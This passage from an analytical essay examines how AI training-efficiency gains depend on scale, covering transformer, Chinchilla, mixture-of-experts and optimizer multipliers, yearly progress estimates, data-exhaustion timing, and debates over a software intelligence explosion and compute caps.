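With these constants, the transformer's multiplier over the LSTM grows as $C^{1-0.067/0.093} = C^{0.28}$, so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. Within the range of the experiments, the multiplier was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a multiplier of about 77, close to the other estimates the team cites, which range from 20 to 60.

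At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, taken as typical of notable models in 2023, the estimated total gain is a factor of 3,360. This is roughly the product of 352 for moving from the LSTM to a transformer sized by an older rule, 3.7 for moving to the Chinchilla rule, and 2.6 for everything else. At $10^{16}$ operations, the total could be only about 20. On this account, most of the measured progress came from using more compute with two old ideas, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule.

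The changes since 2017 have been described as scale-invariant because the modern and retro exponents are nearly equal. But with exponents of 0.093 and 0.089, the modern version's lead would grow by about 10% with each tenfold increase in compute, or by a factor of about 2.4 between $10^{17}$ and $10^{26}$ operations. The experiments are compatible with a constant gain, but they can't rule out growth that would matter at frontier scale.

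### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest runs took roughly $10^{17}$ operations for the LSTM and twice that for the transformers. The fit starts at $10^{16}$ operations, so it covers about a tenfold to twentyfold range of compute. The team extrapolates it about 100,000-fold. Epoch AI calls this kind of extrapolation heroic and says that how the gain depends on scale might change with scale.

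Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their total depends on the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents. When they changed the gap by 25% in either direction and held constant the fitted loss at $10^{16}$ operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they held the coefficient constant instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The confidence intervals on the exponents are at most 0.001 either way, but they reflect only how well a line fits these runs.

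The difference between the two versions gives some idea of the uncertainty. Epoch AI read a total of over 20,000 at $10^{23}$ operations from the earlier version. Extending the revised total to the same budget with the published exponents gives roughly 6,500.

Tuning could also have affected the exponents. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, but the trial runs used about one token per parameter and the final runs used 40. The learning-rate correction for longer runs could differ between architectures. The team acknowledges that a better search might narrow the gap or even change how it scales. Many groups have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but hardly anyone has for LSTMs.

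The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* disputes the small total for changes since 2017. It uses published results for several model families to argue for a compute multiplier of more than 10 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a passage. But those families also differ in their training data, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of architecture or optimizers. Gundlach and colleagues did not vary training data, and they leave it out of their total because they consider the published estimates too uncertain.

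Their least controversial result is that a rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline, so the baseline needs to be named. If a company trained the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute, its efficiency multiplier over the LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, even though the company had discovered nothing new. Its multiplier over an ordinary transformer wouldn't grow at all, because the team assumes that mixtures of experts are always worth a factor of 2. Davidson guesses that most companies compare their methods with last year's, which largely avoids the problem because their compute grows much less between measurements.

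### An error that small runs could not reveal

The gain from adopting the Chinchilla rule, a factor of 3.7, grows with compute, but not simply because one power law is steeper than another. In 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Under their rule, the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the data only as $C^{0.27}$, whereas the Chinchilla rule increases both in equal proportion.

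Gundlach and colleagues took the Chinchilla loss law as correct and calculated what following the older rule would cost. Their formula gives these multipliers for switching to the Chinchilla rule:

| Compute | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| $10^{19}$ | 1.0 |
| $10^{20}$ | 1.2 |
| $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 3.7 |
| $10^{24}$ | 18 |
| $10^{26}$ | 130 |

The last two rows are hypothetical. At $10^{26}$ operations, the older rule would prescribe training a model of 34 trillion parameters on fewer than 500 billion tokens, which no laboratory would have done. But a researcher who compared the two rules at $10^{19}$ operations would have found them equally good.

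Later work traced the error partly to the small size of the 2020 models. The fits also left out embedding parameters, which make up a large share of a small model, and every run used the same warm-up length, which was too long for the shorter runs. These problems distorted the small runs more than the large ones, which changed the slope of the fitted line.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Gundlach and colleagues' weakest assumption is probably that mixtures of experts give a constant twofold efficiency gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that several studies have found a larger gain that grows with compute.

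In the most detailed study, *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Ant Group trained more than 300 models to measure the compute multiplier of mixtures of experts over dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. They first fitted separate rules for each kind of model to set the learning rate, batch size and balance between model size and data. Then they varied the share of experts active for each token while keeping the operations per token constant. At every compute budget from $10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, activating a smaller share gave a lower loss, down to the smallest share they tried, 0.8%.

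Their fitted formula has the form

$$\text{multiplier} = \hat{A}^{\,\alpha + \beta \log G + \gamma(\log G)^2}, \qquad \alpha = a + d\log C$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the active share with a small correction that limits the gain from extreme sparsity, and $G$ measures how finely the model divides its experts. The constant $d$ is negative. More compute therefore makes the exponent more negative, and since $\hat{A}$ is well below 1, the multiplier rises. With 3.1% of experts active and $G = 12$, the published constants give about 2.9 at $10^{18}$ operations, 4.6 at $10^{20}$ and 7.2 at $10^{22}$. Continued to $10^{26}$, the formula gives 18.

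The team tested the prediction for $10^{22}$ operations with two larger models, a mixture with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. Both trained on the same trillion tokens. The mixture finished with a slightly lower training loss and did slightly better on benchmarks, using less than a seventh of the compute. This is good evidence because the team predicted the result from runs at least ten times smaller. However, it tests the curve with only one pair of models, far below $10^{26}$ operations.

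The mixture saved operations but not text, since both models in that test read the same trillion tokens and the token multiplier was therefore close to 1. Under the team's rules, a mixture should also be trained on about 1.8 times as many tokens as a dense model at $10^{22}$ operations. *Scaling Laws Across Model Architectures* (2024) estimates that mixtures use data only about 16% more efficiently at a fixed compute budget. A mixture also needs far more memory than its operation count suggests, because the chips have to store all of its parameters, 17.5 billion in this case.

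Other studies also find that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with scale, but they differ on its size. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024) found that the gap between mixtures and dense models widens with model size and training budget. Forethought takes a multiplier of 20 at $10^{20}$ operations from that paper, more than four times what the Ant Group formula gives at the same budget. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) also reports a growing advantage between $10^{18}$ and $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, but it adds little independent support because it too describes Ant Group's Ling models.

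The earliest large study, from 2022, reached the opposite conclusion. It found that mixtures were more efficient only up to a certain model size, according to *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025). This may be because the study kept the dataset fixed, and mixtures need more data to perform at their best. More recently, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derived the same exponents for mixtures as for dense networks of equal active size, plus an extra cost for choosing experts. With equal exponents, the multiplier would level off. The experiments so far favour continued growth, but the theory is a reason not to count on a factor of 18 at the frontier.

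### Gains that depend on what is measured

In multi-token prediction, the model learns to predict several upcoming tokens at each position instead of one. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) tested this with six models of 300 million to 13 billion parameters, each trained on at least 91 billion tokens of code. On two sets of programming problems, the smaller models did worse than the baseline and the larger ones did better. The paper suggests that researchers had overlooked the method because it helps only at scale.

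The larger models also had fewer training tokens per parameter, however. On 91 billion tokens, the smallest model would get about 300 tokens per parameter and the largest only 7. The benefit might come from larger model size, less training per parameter, or both. A frontier run on 20 or more tokens per parameter could therefore benefit less than the 13-billion-parameter result suggests. The scores also measure the share of problems solved, so they can't be converted directly into a compute multiplier.

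Retrieval can appear to grow or shrink with scale depending on the measure. A retrieval system searches a collection of documents when someone asks a question and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, tested how much this helps models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens. They modelled the loss as

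$$L(N,D,R) = P(N,D) - c\,N^{-\delta}\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{-\zeta}\log(1 + \eta R)$$

where $P$ is the loss without retrieval, $R$ is the number of tokens in the document collection, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Positive values of $\delta$ and $\zeta$ mean that retrieval helps small models and lightly trained models most.

On seven of nine benchmarks, the fits showed that pattern for the probability the model gave to the correct answer. But on multiple-choice questions, larger and more heavily trained models generally gained more in accuracy. Retrieved text can raise the probability a small model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one, which improves the score based on the correct answer's probability without changing which answer the model picks.

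Enlarging the document collection soon added little. A collection with one token per model parameter typically gave 91% of the largest observed gain. Documents the model had already seen in training gave 72% to 92% of the gain from unseen ones.

The small models' advantage on the first measure may come partly from poor tuning. Singh and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1 at every size. In the Wen benchmark, AdamW's best learning rate for a 130-million-parameter model was more than 20 times higher. If these settings left the smallest models further from their best performance than the larger ones, retrieval had more room to improve them.

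### What laboratories report

Companies that train frontier models have seen many more of these comparisons than they publish. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." The GPT-4.5 team did several very large test runs before the main one. Paino's remark is strong evidence that small-scale gains often disappoint, but it doesn't distinguish gains that truly shrink from those that were never real or needed different settings in a larger model.

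Two Anthropic co-founders credit much of AI's recent progress to the ideas that do work. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities, though he still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. On the same day, Sam McCandlish wrote that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, which let models do more with the same compute or less, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

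The OpenAI and Anthropic statements are compatible, because a company can reject most of the ideas that look good on small models and still progress quickly with the rest. If capabilities rise while training compute stays roughly level, older innovations whose gains grow with scale can't explain much of the rise, because those gains grow only when compute does. Epoch AI makes a similar point about the year before its article and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. However, Kaplan's statement is about capabilities as a whole, which also depend on training after pretraining.

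### Testing ideas at a series of sizes

Laboratories test ideas on a series of increasingly large models, often called a scaling ladder. Researchers try many ideas on small models, retune the promising ones at the next size, and drop those whose gain disappears. Before each step, they can predict the next result from the previous ones, as Tian and colleagues did. A wrong prediction suggests that the trend is unreliable.

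Suppose a company plans a run of $10^{26}$ operations and has 200 ideas to test:

| Operations per run | Model size at 20 tokens per parameter | Ideas tested | Runs per idea | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{19}$ | 290 million | 200 | 20 | $4 \times 10^{22}$ |
| $10^{21}$ | 2.9 billion | 20 | 5 | $1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| $10^{23}$ | 29 billion | 4 | 1 | $4 \times 10^{23}$ |

Including baseline runs, the tests use about $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or 0.65% of the final run's compute. The last step uses most of that and leaves a factor of 1,000 to extrapolate across, instead of 10 million.

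The benefit of the larger steps can be calculated. Suppose researchers measure a multiplier at two budgets that differ by a factor $r$, each time with a relative error $\sigma$, and extend the power law by a further factor $X$. The error in the forecast is then approximately

$$\sigma\sqrt{(1+x)^2 + x^2}, \qquad x = \frac{\ln X}{\ln r}$$

If each measurement has a 5% error, a forecast of the gain at $10^{26}$ operations based on tests at $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6. Testing at $10^{21}$ and $10^{23}$ instead reduces that factor to about 1.16. Both figures assume that a power law holds up to $10^{26}$, so the true uncertainty is larger.

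The second step also removes ideas that were just lucky. If all 200 ideas were worthless and the company ran each once, with as much random variation as in Narang and colleagues' baseline runs, the luckiest would still finish with a loss about 0.014 below the baseline's average. At around $10^{20}$ operations, that looks like an 11% saving in compute. This apparent saving would vanish at the next size, but not because of the change in scale. Rerunning the small test with new random seeds would reveal the fluke with less compute.

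This problem gets worse when AI agents search for improvements, because they can try many more changes than people. The luckiest of 10,000 worthless changes would appear to save about 15%. An agent that keeps adjusting a model against the same held-out text may also find changes that suit only that text, so the next test needs fresh text as well as a larger model.

A company that tests ideas on a ladder can also reject good ones. Multi-token prediction would have failed a test at 300 million parameters, and the Chinchilla rule would have shown no advantage at $10^{19}$ operations. A company can reduce this risk by looking at how an idea's multiplier changes with scale as well as at its size. An idea whose multiplier rises from 0.9 to 1.0 over two steps may deserve a third test more than one whose multiplier falls from 1.3 to 1.1. Forethought points out that gains that grow with scale become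 easier to recognise in larger experiments, because they eventually exceed any difference that tuning could explain.

Some useful ideas can be tested with little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Among innovations that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled each year. Even so, Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow such innovation dramatically. The list contains only ideas that two successful models adopted, so it shows that small experiments can find gains that hold at scale, but not how often they do.

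## Using published multipliers in forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress use two kinds of efficiency figure. An experiment on one method gives a multiplier, such as the 1.4 that Qiu and colleagues measured for Muon. A statistical study of released models gives a yearly rate, the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year. Yearly rates compound, so a threefold rate reduces the compute needed by a factor of 243 after five years. A multiplier of 3 from a single method applies only once, and only if the gain holds at scale.

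### Yearly rates from released models

The best-known rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known losses on Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank. They then fitted a version of the loss law that also gives each model credit for its release date:

$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{pt})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{qt})^{\beta}}$$

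Here $t$ is the number of years between a reference date and the model's release. One year of progress lowers the second term as much as multiplying the training data by $e^{q}$ would, so $q$ is the growth rate of "effective data". Likewise, $p$ is the growth rate of effective parameters. Because compute is proportional to $N \times D$, the sum of the two rates is the growth rate of effective compute. The team found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a roughly threefold gain per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

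Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores instead of loss. Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so the team combined 38 of them into one capability scale covering 179 models. They described the capability $C$ of a model trained with $F$ operations as

$$C = k\log F + b$$

The slope $k$ measures the effect of more compute and was estimated from three families of Llama models, each with a single training recipe. The constant $b$ measures software quality. With an average $k$ of 0.168 and $b$ rising by 0.297 a year among leading models, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

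The result depends heavily on $k$, because any improvement not attributed to compute is attributed to software. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a yearly factor of 4, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20. The confidence intervals for the three families run from 1 to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) drew a line through the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and found a factor of 16 to 60. That figure describes catching up, meaning how quickly it gets cheaper to match something another model can already do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, got about 3 from a statistical model. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 and "Rosetta Stone" papers, reviewed all these estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026 and added a best guess of his own:

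| Estimate | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64, with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 |
| Anson Ho's best guess, all training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The last two ranges are 80% intervals, and both estimates cover post-training as well as pretraining. Much of the uncertainty comes from small samples. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Extending this comparison over a year gives an efficiency gain of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million times.

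### Whitfill's objection

Ho and colleagues' 2024 formula assumes that all models released on the same date have equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this rules out any difference between Anthropic, xAI and a university in the same year. He adds a term $\epsilon$ for the part of a laboratory's algorithmic quality that the data doesn't include. Leaving out model size for simplicity, the loss becomes

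$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta\,(\ln D + qt + \epsilon)$$

A regression that omits $\epsilon$ attributes the effect of $\epsilon$ to the variables correlated with it. If the laboratories with the most data also have the best algorithms, the regression attributes some of their algorithmic advantage to data, so it overestimates $\beta$ and underestimates $q$, the rate of progress. The bias is reversed if laboratories with better algorithms use less data because they need less to match their competitors.

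In Whitfill's simulations, algorithms improved by 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns that the size of these errors depends on how much laboratories are assumed to differ.

In his Epoch AI article, Ho also offers some evidence that the published rate is too high, an objection he calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The value of $\beta$ is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The rate $q$ is the yearly fall in the logarithm of the loss, divided by $\beta$, so as a first pass he concludes that $q$ could be overstated ninefold. Dividing the logarithm of a threefold yearly gain by nine leaves a gain of only about 13% a year.

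Most of that ninefold gap probably arises because Ho and colleagues set the irreducible loss $E$ to zero. Their exponent therefore describes the total loss, while the experimental one describes only the loss above $E$. On the fitted curve from the first worked example, an exponent of 0.367 for the loss above $E$ corresponds to about 0.05 for the total loss. Setting $E$ to zero should shrink the yearly fall in the logarithm of the loss by a similar proportion, so it needn't change $q$. Ho and colleagues report that including an irreducible loss made little difference to their doubling times. Selection bias could still be large in either direction, but the gap between 0.37 and 0.04 is weak evidence of its size.

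Both of Ho's papers also assume that a year's progress saves the same share of compute at every scale. In the 2024 paper, versions of the formula with different or changing exponents fitted held-out data almost as well as the chosen one, so the data couldn't show whether this assumption is correct. The 2025 paper acknowledges that compute requirements might fall faster at $10^{25}$ operations than at $10^{21}$, but had too little data to test this. Epoch AI's forecasting tool *GATE* (2025), which models how AI automation could affect the economy, makes the same simplification by treating algorithmic progress as a single number, and lists this among its limitations.

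### What else goes into an observed rate

Yearly rates are less affected by the problem of small experiments because they come from complete models. A company that releases a large model has usually dropped the ideas that failed in testing, and the remaining ones already work together, so nobody has to multiply separate gains. The problem still affects them somewhat because the 2024 dataset covers eight orders of magnitude of compute and includes many small models.

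Observed rates of software progress can also be misleading. Gundlach and colleagues showed that if an architecture's advantage grows with compute, merely training larger models will look like software progress. Observed rates also include gains from better data and from training aimed at the benchmarks used for the measurement.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, can make the compute saving look very large. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. The multiplier is about 33 if only the student's compute is counted, but 1/1.03, or slightly less than 1, if the teacher's is included. If the teacher's compute were split among 100 students, the multiplier would be 25. A company catching up with an existing model can use the larger figures, but a company training the first model at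 a new level of capability has no teacher.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) tries to separate the causes in one case. Training a model to match GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and the nanochat project now does it for $73, a reduction of about 600 times in seven years. The post suggests this breakdown:

- a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware
- a factor of 5 from better learning algorithms
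- a factor of 2.5 from using the hardware better
- a factor of 8 from better data

These are rough guesses, and the post's author has no experience training language models. But they show how much the definition matters. The whole reduction is a factor of 2.5 a year. Without cheaper hardware it is 1.9, and the learning algorithms alone account for only 1.26.

The same post warns against counting a gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the larger cluster keeps them busy only 40% of the time instead of the usual 60%. Engineers then bring the figure back up to 60%. They might call this a multiplier of 1.5, but a forecaster who has already counted the new chips at 60% shouldn't count the gain again.

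### The date when public text runs out

A multiplier for a single method can delay a shortage of text, and a simple formula shows by how much. Suppose a leading run needs $D_0$ tokens today, the need grows $g$-fold a year, and the stock of usable text is $S$. A method with token multiplier $m$ cuts the need to $D_0g^t/m$ after $t$ years. Setting that equal to $S$ gives

$$t = \frac{\ln(S/D_0)}{\ln g} + \frac{\ln m}{\ln g}$$

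The first term is the date without the method, and the second is the delay. Because the delay is proportional to the logarithm of $m$, a multiplier of 10 produces a delay only about three times as long as a multiplier of 2 does.

Epoch AI estimates that datasets for language models grow 3.7-fold a year. Its figure for the growth of frontier training compute, about fivefold a year since 2020, offers a check. If model size and data grew in equal proportion, data would grow by the square root of 5, or 2.2-fold a year. Datasets may have grown faster than that because companies now train models on many more tokens per parameter. The two rates give these delays:

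| Token multiplier | Delay if data use grows 3.7-fold a year | Delay if it grows 2.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 years | 2.9 years |
| 5 | 1.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 1.6 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 1.1 | 4 weeks | 6 weeks |

For example, if a training run uses 30 trillion tokens, the stock of text is 300 trillion, and runs grow 3.7-fold a year, the text would last 1.8 years without the new method. The tenfold ratio matches Epoch AI's estimate that the largest public datasets are about ten times larger than those in use. But that estimate counts unfiltered text. If only a tenth of it were worth using, today's run would already need all of it, so an error in the estimate of usable text can matter as much as a tenfold multiplier.

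On the date the text runs out, the run uses the entire stock of 300 trillion tokens, so the right value of $m$ is the multiplier at that size, whatever the size of the experiment that produced the claim. Repetition shows how much the multiplier can change with scale. Under Qin and colleagues' law, unlimited repetition makes a 12-billion-token corpus equivalent to at most 5 times as much text, and a multiplier of 5 would delay the date by 1.2 years. At 1.4 trillion tokens, the maximum is 1.6, which would delay it by four months. Extending the law to 300 trillion tokens, still at 20 tokens per parameter, gives 1.06, a delay of less than three weeks.

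That last figure is extrapolated far beyond any experiment, and other measurements suggest a slower decline. Chai and Xiong's penalty for repetition implies that four passes over 1.4 trillion tokens are worth about 2.6 times the corpus, or a delay of nearly nine months. But using a result from a few billion tokens without adjustment would mean assuming that the gain stays constant over a roughly hundred-thousandfold increase in data.

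The formula also assumes that the company uses the new method to train on less text. If it trains on the same amount and gets a better model instead, the text runs out on the original date. The observed 3.7-fold growth comes from companies that were already adopting more efficient methods, so only savings beyond the usual ones will delay the date.

A forecaster who mistakes a one-off multiplier for a yearly rate will get a very different answer. In the example, a single 1.5-fold gain in data efficiency adds about four months. If data efficiency instead improved by an extra factor of 1.5 every year, the need for text would grow only 2.5-fold a year, and the date would move by more than nine months.

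### Discounting a published multiplier

Before entering a claim in a forecast, a reader can correct it in five steps:

1. Divide the multiplier by the speedup that proper tuning would give the baseline. If the new method was also badly tuned, multiply by the speedup it would gain.
2. Divide by 1 plus the compute the claim leaves out, as a fraction of the new run's ordinary training compute.
3. Extend the trend over model sizes to the planned run, using more than one plausible curve.
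4. Check whether the forecast already includes the method or others that overlap with it.
5. Enter a range that includes 1, unless someone has tested the method near the planned scale against a well-tuned baseline.

Moonshot AI's claim that Muon makes training about twice as efficient as AdamW has enough follow-up work to go through all five.

The largest correction is for how well the baseline was tuned. With both optimizers well tuned, Qiu and colleagues measured a multiplier of only 1.4 for Muon. That figure leaves out Muon's own computation. Wen and colleagues put this overhead at no more than 10% in good implementations, and the full 10% would reduce the multiplier to 1.27.

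Muon's gain may stay constant with scale, as it did in Qiu and colleagues' models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. It may also shrink. Lingle's larger comparison implies a token multiplier of 1.27 at 4.7 billion parameters, and a power law through the two results gives 0.99 at 100 billion, or 0.90 after accounting for the overhead. This decline may not be real, because the two studies used different models and settings. Large batches also favour Muon and could make the gain greater than either study suggests. A reasonable range for the compute multiplier at 100 billion parameters is therefore 0.9 to 1.3, with a middle value of about 1.1.

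How much a method's gain overlaps with gains already counted depends on the forecast. For a company that already trains with Muon, such as Moonshot AI, Muon's multiplier is 1, meaning no further gain. Muon's gain also shouldn't be multiplied by the full gain from Hyperball, because the experiments that measured the combination included both. For a bundle of methods that nobody has tested together, earlier results give a rough idea of how far the combined gain falls short of the product of the separate gains. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, changes whose separate gains multiply to 3.55 gave a gain of between 1.33 and 2.7 when measured together. On a logarithmic scale, that is 22% to 78% of the predicted gain. If the same range applied to three methods worth 1.3 each, their product of 2.2 would shrink to between 1.2 and 1.9.

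| Stage | Muon's multiplier over AdamW |
|---|---|
| Published claim | 2 |
| After correcting the baseline | 1.4 |
| After adding the optimizer's own compute | 1.27 |
| At 100 billion parameters | 0.9 to 1.3 |

With frontier compute growing fivefold a year, a multiplier of 2 equals about five months of growth, and one of 1.1 equals about three weeks. The optimizer's overhead doesn't affect the text forecast, so the token multiplier is 1.0 to 1.4. At 3.7-fold annual growth, that delays the shortage by at most three months, while the published multiplier would delay it by more than six.

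### Whether AI research could accelerate without more compute

The same adjustments also affect forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI software, and the improved systems then do research even faster. This would happen too quickly for the supply of chips to grow much. Whether progress would accelerate depends on the return to research, often written $r$. If doubling cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by $2^r$, the simplest models predict acceleration when $r$ is above 1.

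Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) mostly argues that such an acceleration could happen, but concedes that scale-dependent gains are a serious obstacle. Past estimates of $r$ come from years when training compute was growing rapidly. If the same research effort would have produced half the growth in efficiency with training compute held constant, $r$ would be half as large. Published estimates lie on both sides of 1, so halving them could rule out an acceleration.

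The "half as fast" estimate has some experimental support. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought calculated that algorithms improved by a factor of 21,400 as compute grew, but would have improved by a factor of only 155 at a constant $10^{18}$ operations. It converted these into doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. Those times depend on which years are counted, but their ratio doesn't, because the logarithm of 155 is about half that of 21,400. Nearly all of the remaining gain came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, a switch that a field already using transformers can't make again.

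In the Epoch AI article, Ho finds this argument suggestive but considers the evidence shaky, because it comes mainly from small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues and their long extrapolation. Ho also thinks better data is a more plausible explanation for the latest progress than scale-dependent methods, and better data might not need larger training runs. He still expects compute to be a strong constraint, because if large gains at fixed compute were easy to find, someone would probably have found them already.

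Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer a possible answer. They first describe an extreme case in which capability $C$ depends on algorithms $A$ and training compute $T$ as

$$C = \min(A,T)\cdot T$$

With $T$ fixed at 10, improving $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving $A$ further has no effect. Past data would look like this if compute limited what algorithms could achieve, but it might also look like this if researchers focused on methods for large runs because they expected compute to grow. If compute had been fixed, they would have had more reason to look for methods that improve small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. In that case, measurements from the years of growing compute would understate what researchers could achieve without that growth.

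There is little evidence so far for this objection, though it is reasonable. The same paper describes a test in which AI agents worked on a small, fixed task: speeding up the training of a GPT-2-sized model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per run. People continued to find improvements at about $2,500 of labour for each 1% speedup. Many people had already worked on the task, which made further gains harder to find, and newer agents may do better. Still, the result doesn't suggest that AI agents would quickly find large gains at a fixed scale.

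The choice of yearly rate matters at least as much as the dispute over scale. On a path of steady growth, Cunningham and colleagues show that the return to research equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They assume that inputs triple each year, which gives:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Return if progress is half as fast at fixed compute |
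|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.05 |

Cunningham and colleagues' condition for acceleration also depends on how much more capable AI increases research productivity. With a yearly gain of 3, a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to increase research productivity by 15% to meet the condition. They estimate the actual increase at about 9%, based on a fourfold speedup that Anthropic's engineers reported after a 16-point rise, and think even that is probably too high. They conclude that AI research is not yet accelerating on its own.

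Ho's yearly gain of 10 would change that conclusion, because the required increase would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. If half of that progress depended on growing compute, the required increase would go back up to about 15%. Research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would lower the return again. These estimates are too uncertain for the calculation to show which side of the threshold the field is on.

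The same uncertainty affects proposals to limit the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a proposal to cap them at $10^{24}$ operations and assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a run at the cap in three years would match a run of $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ operations today. If progress at fixed compute were half as fast, the capped run would match a run of only about $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations today, and the cap would remain effective for twice as long.
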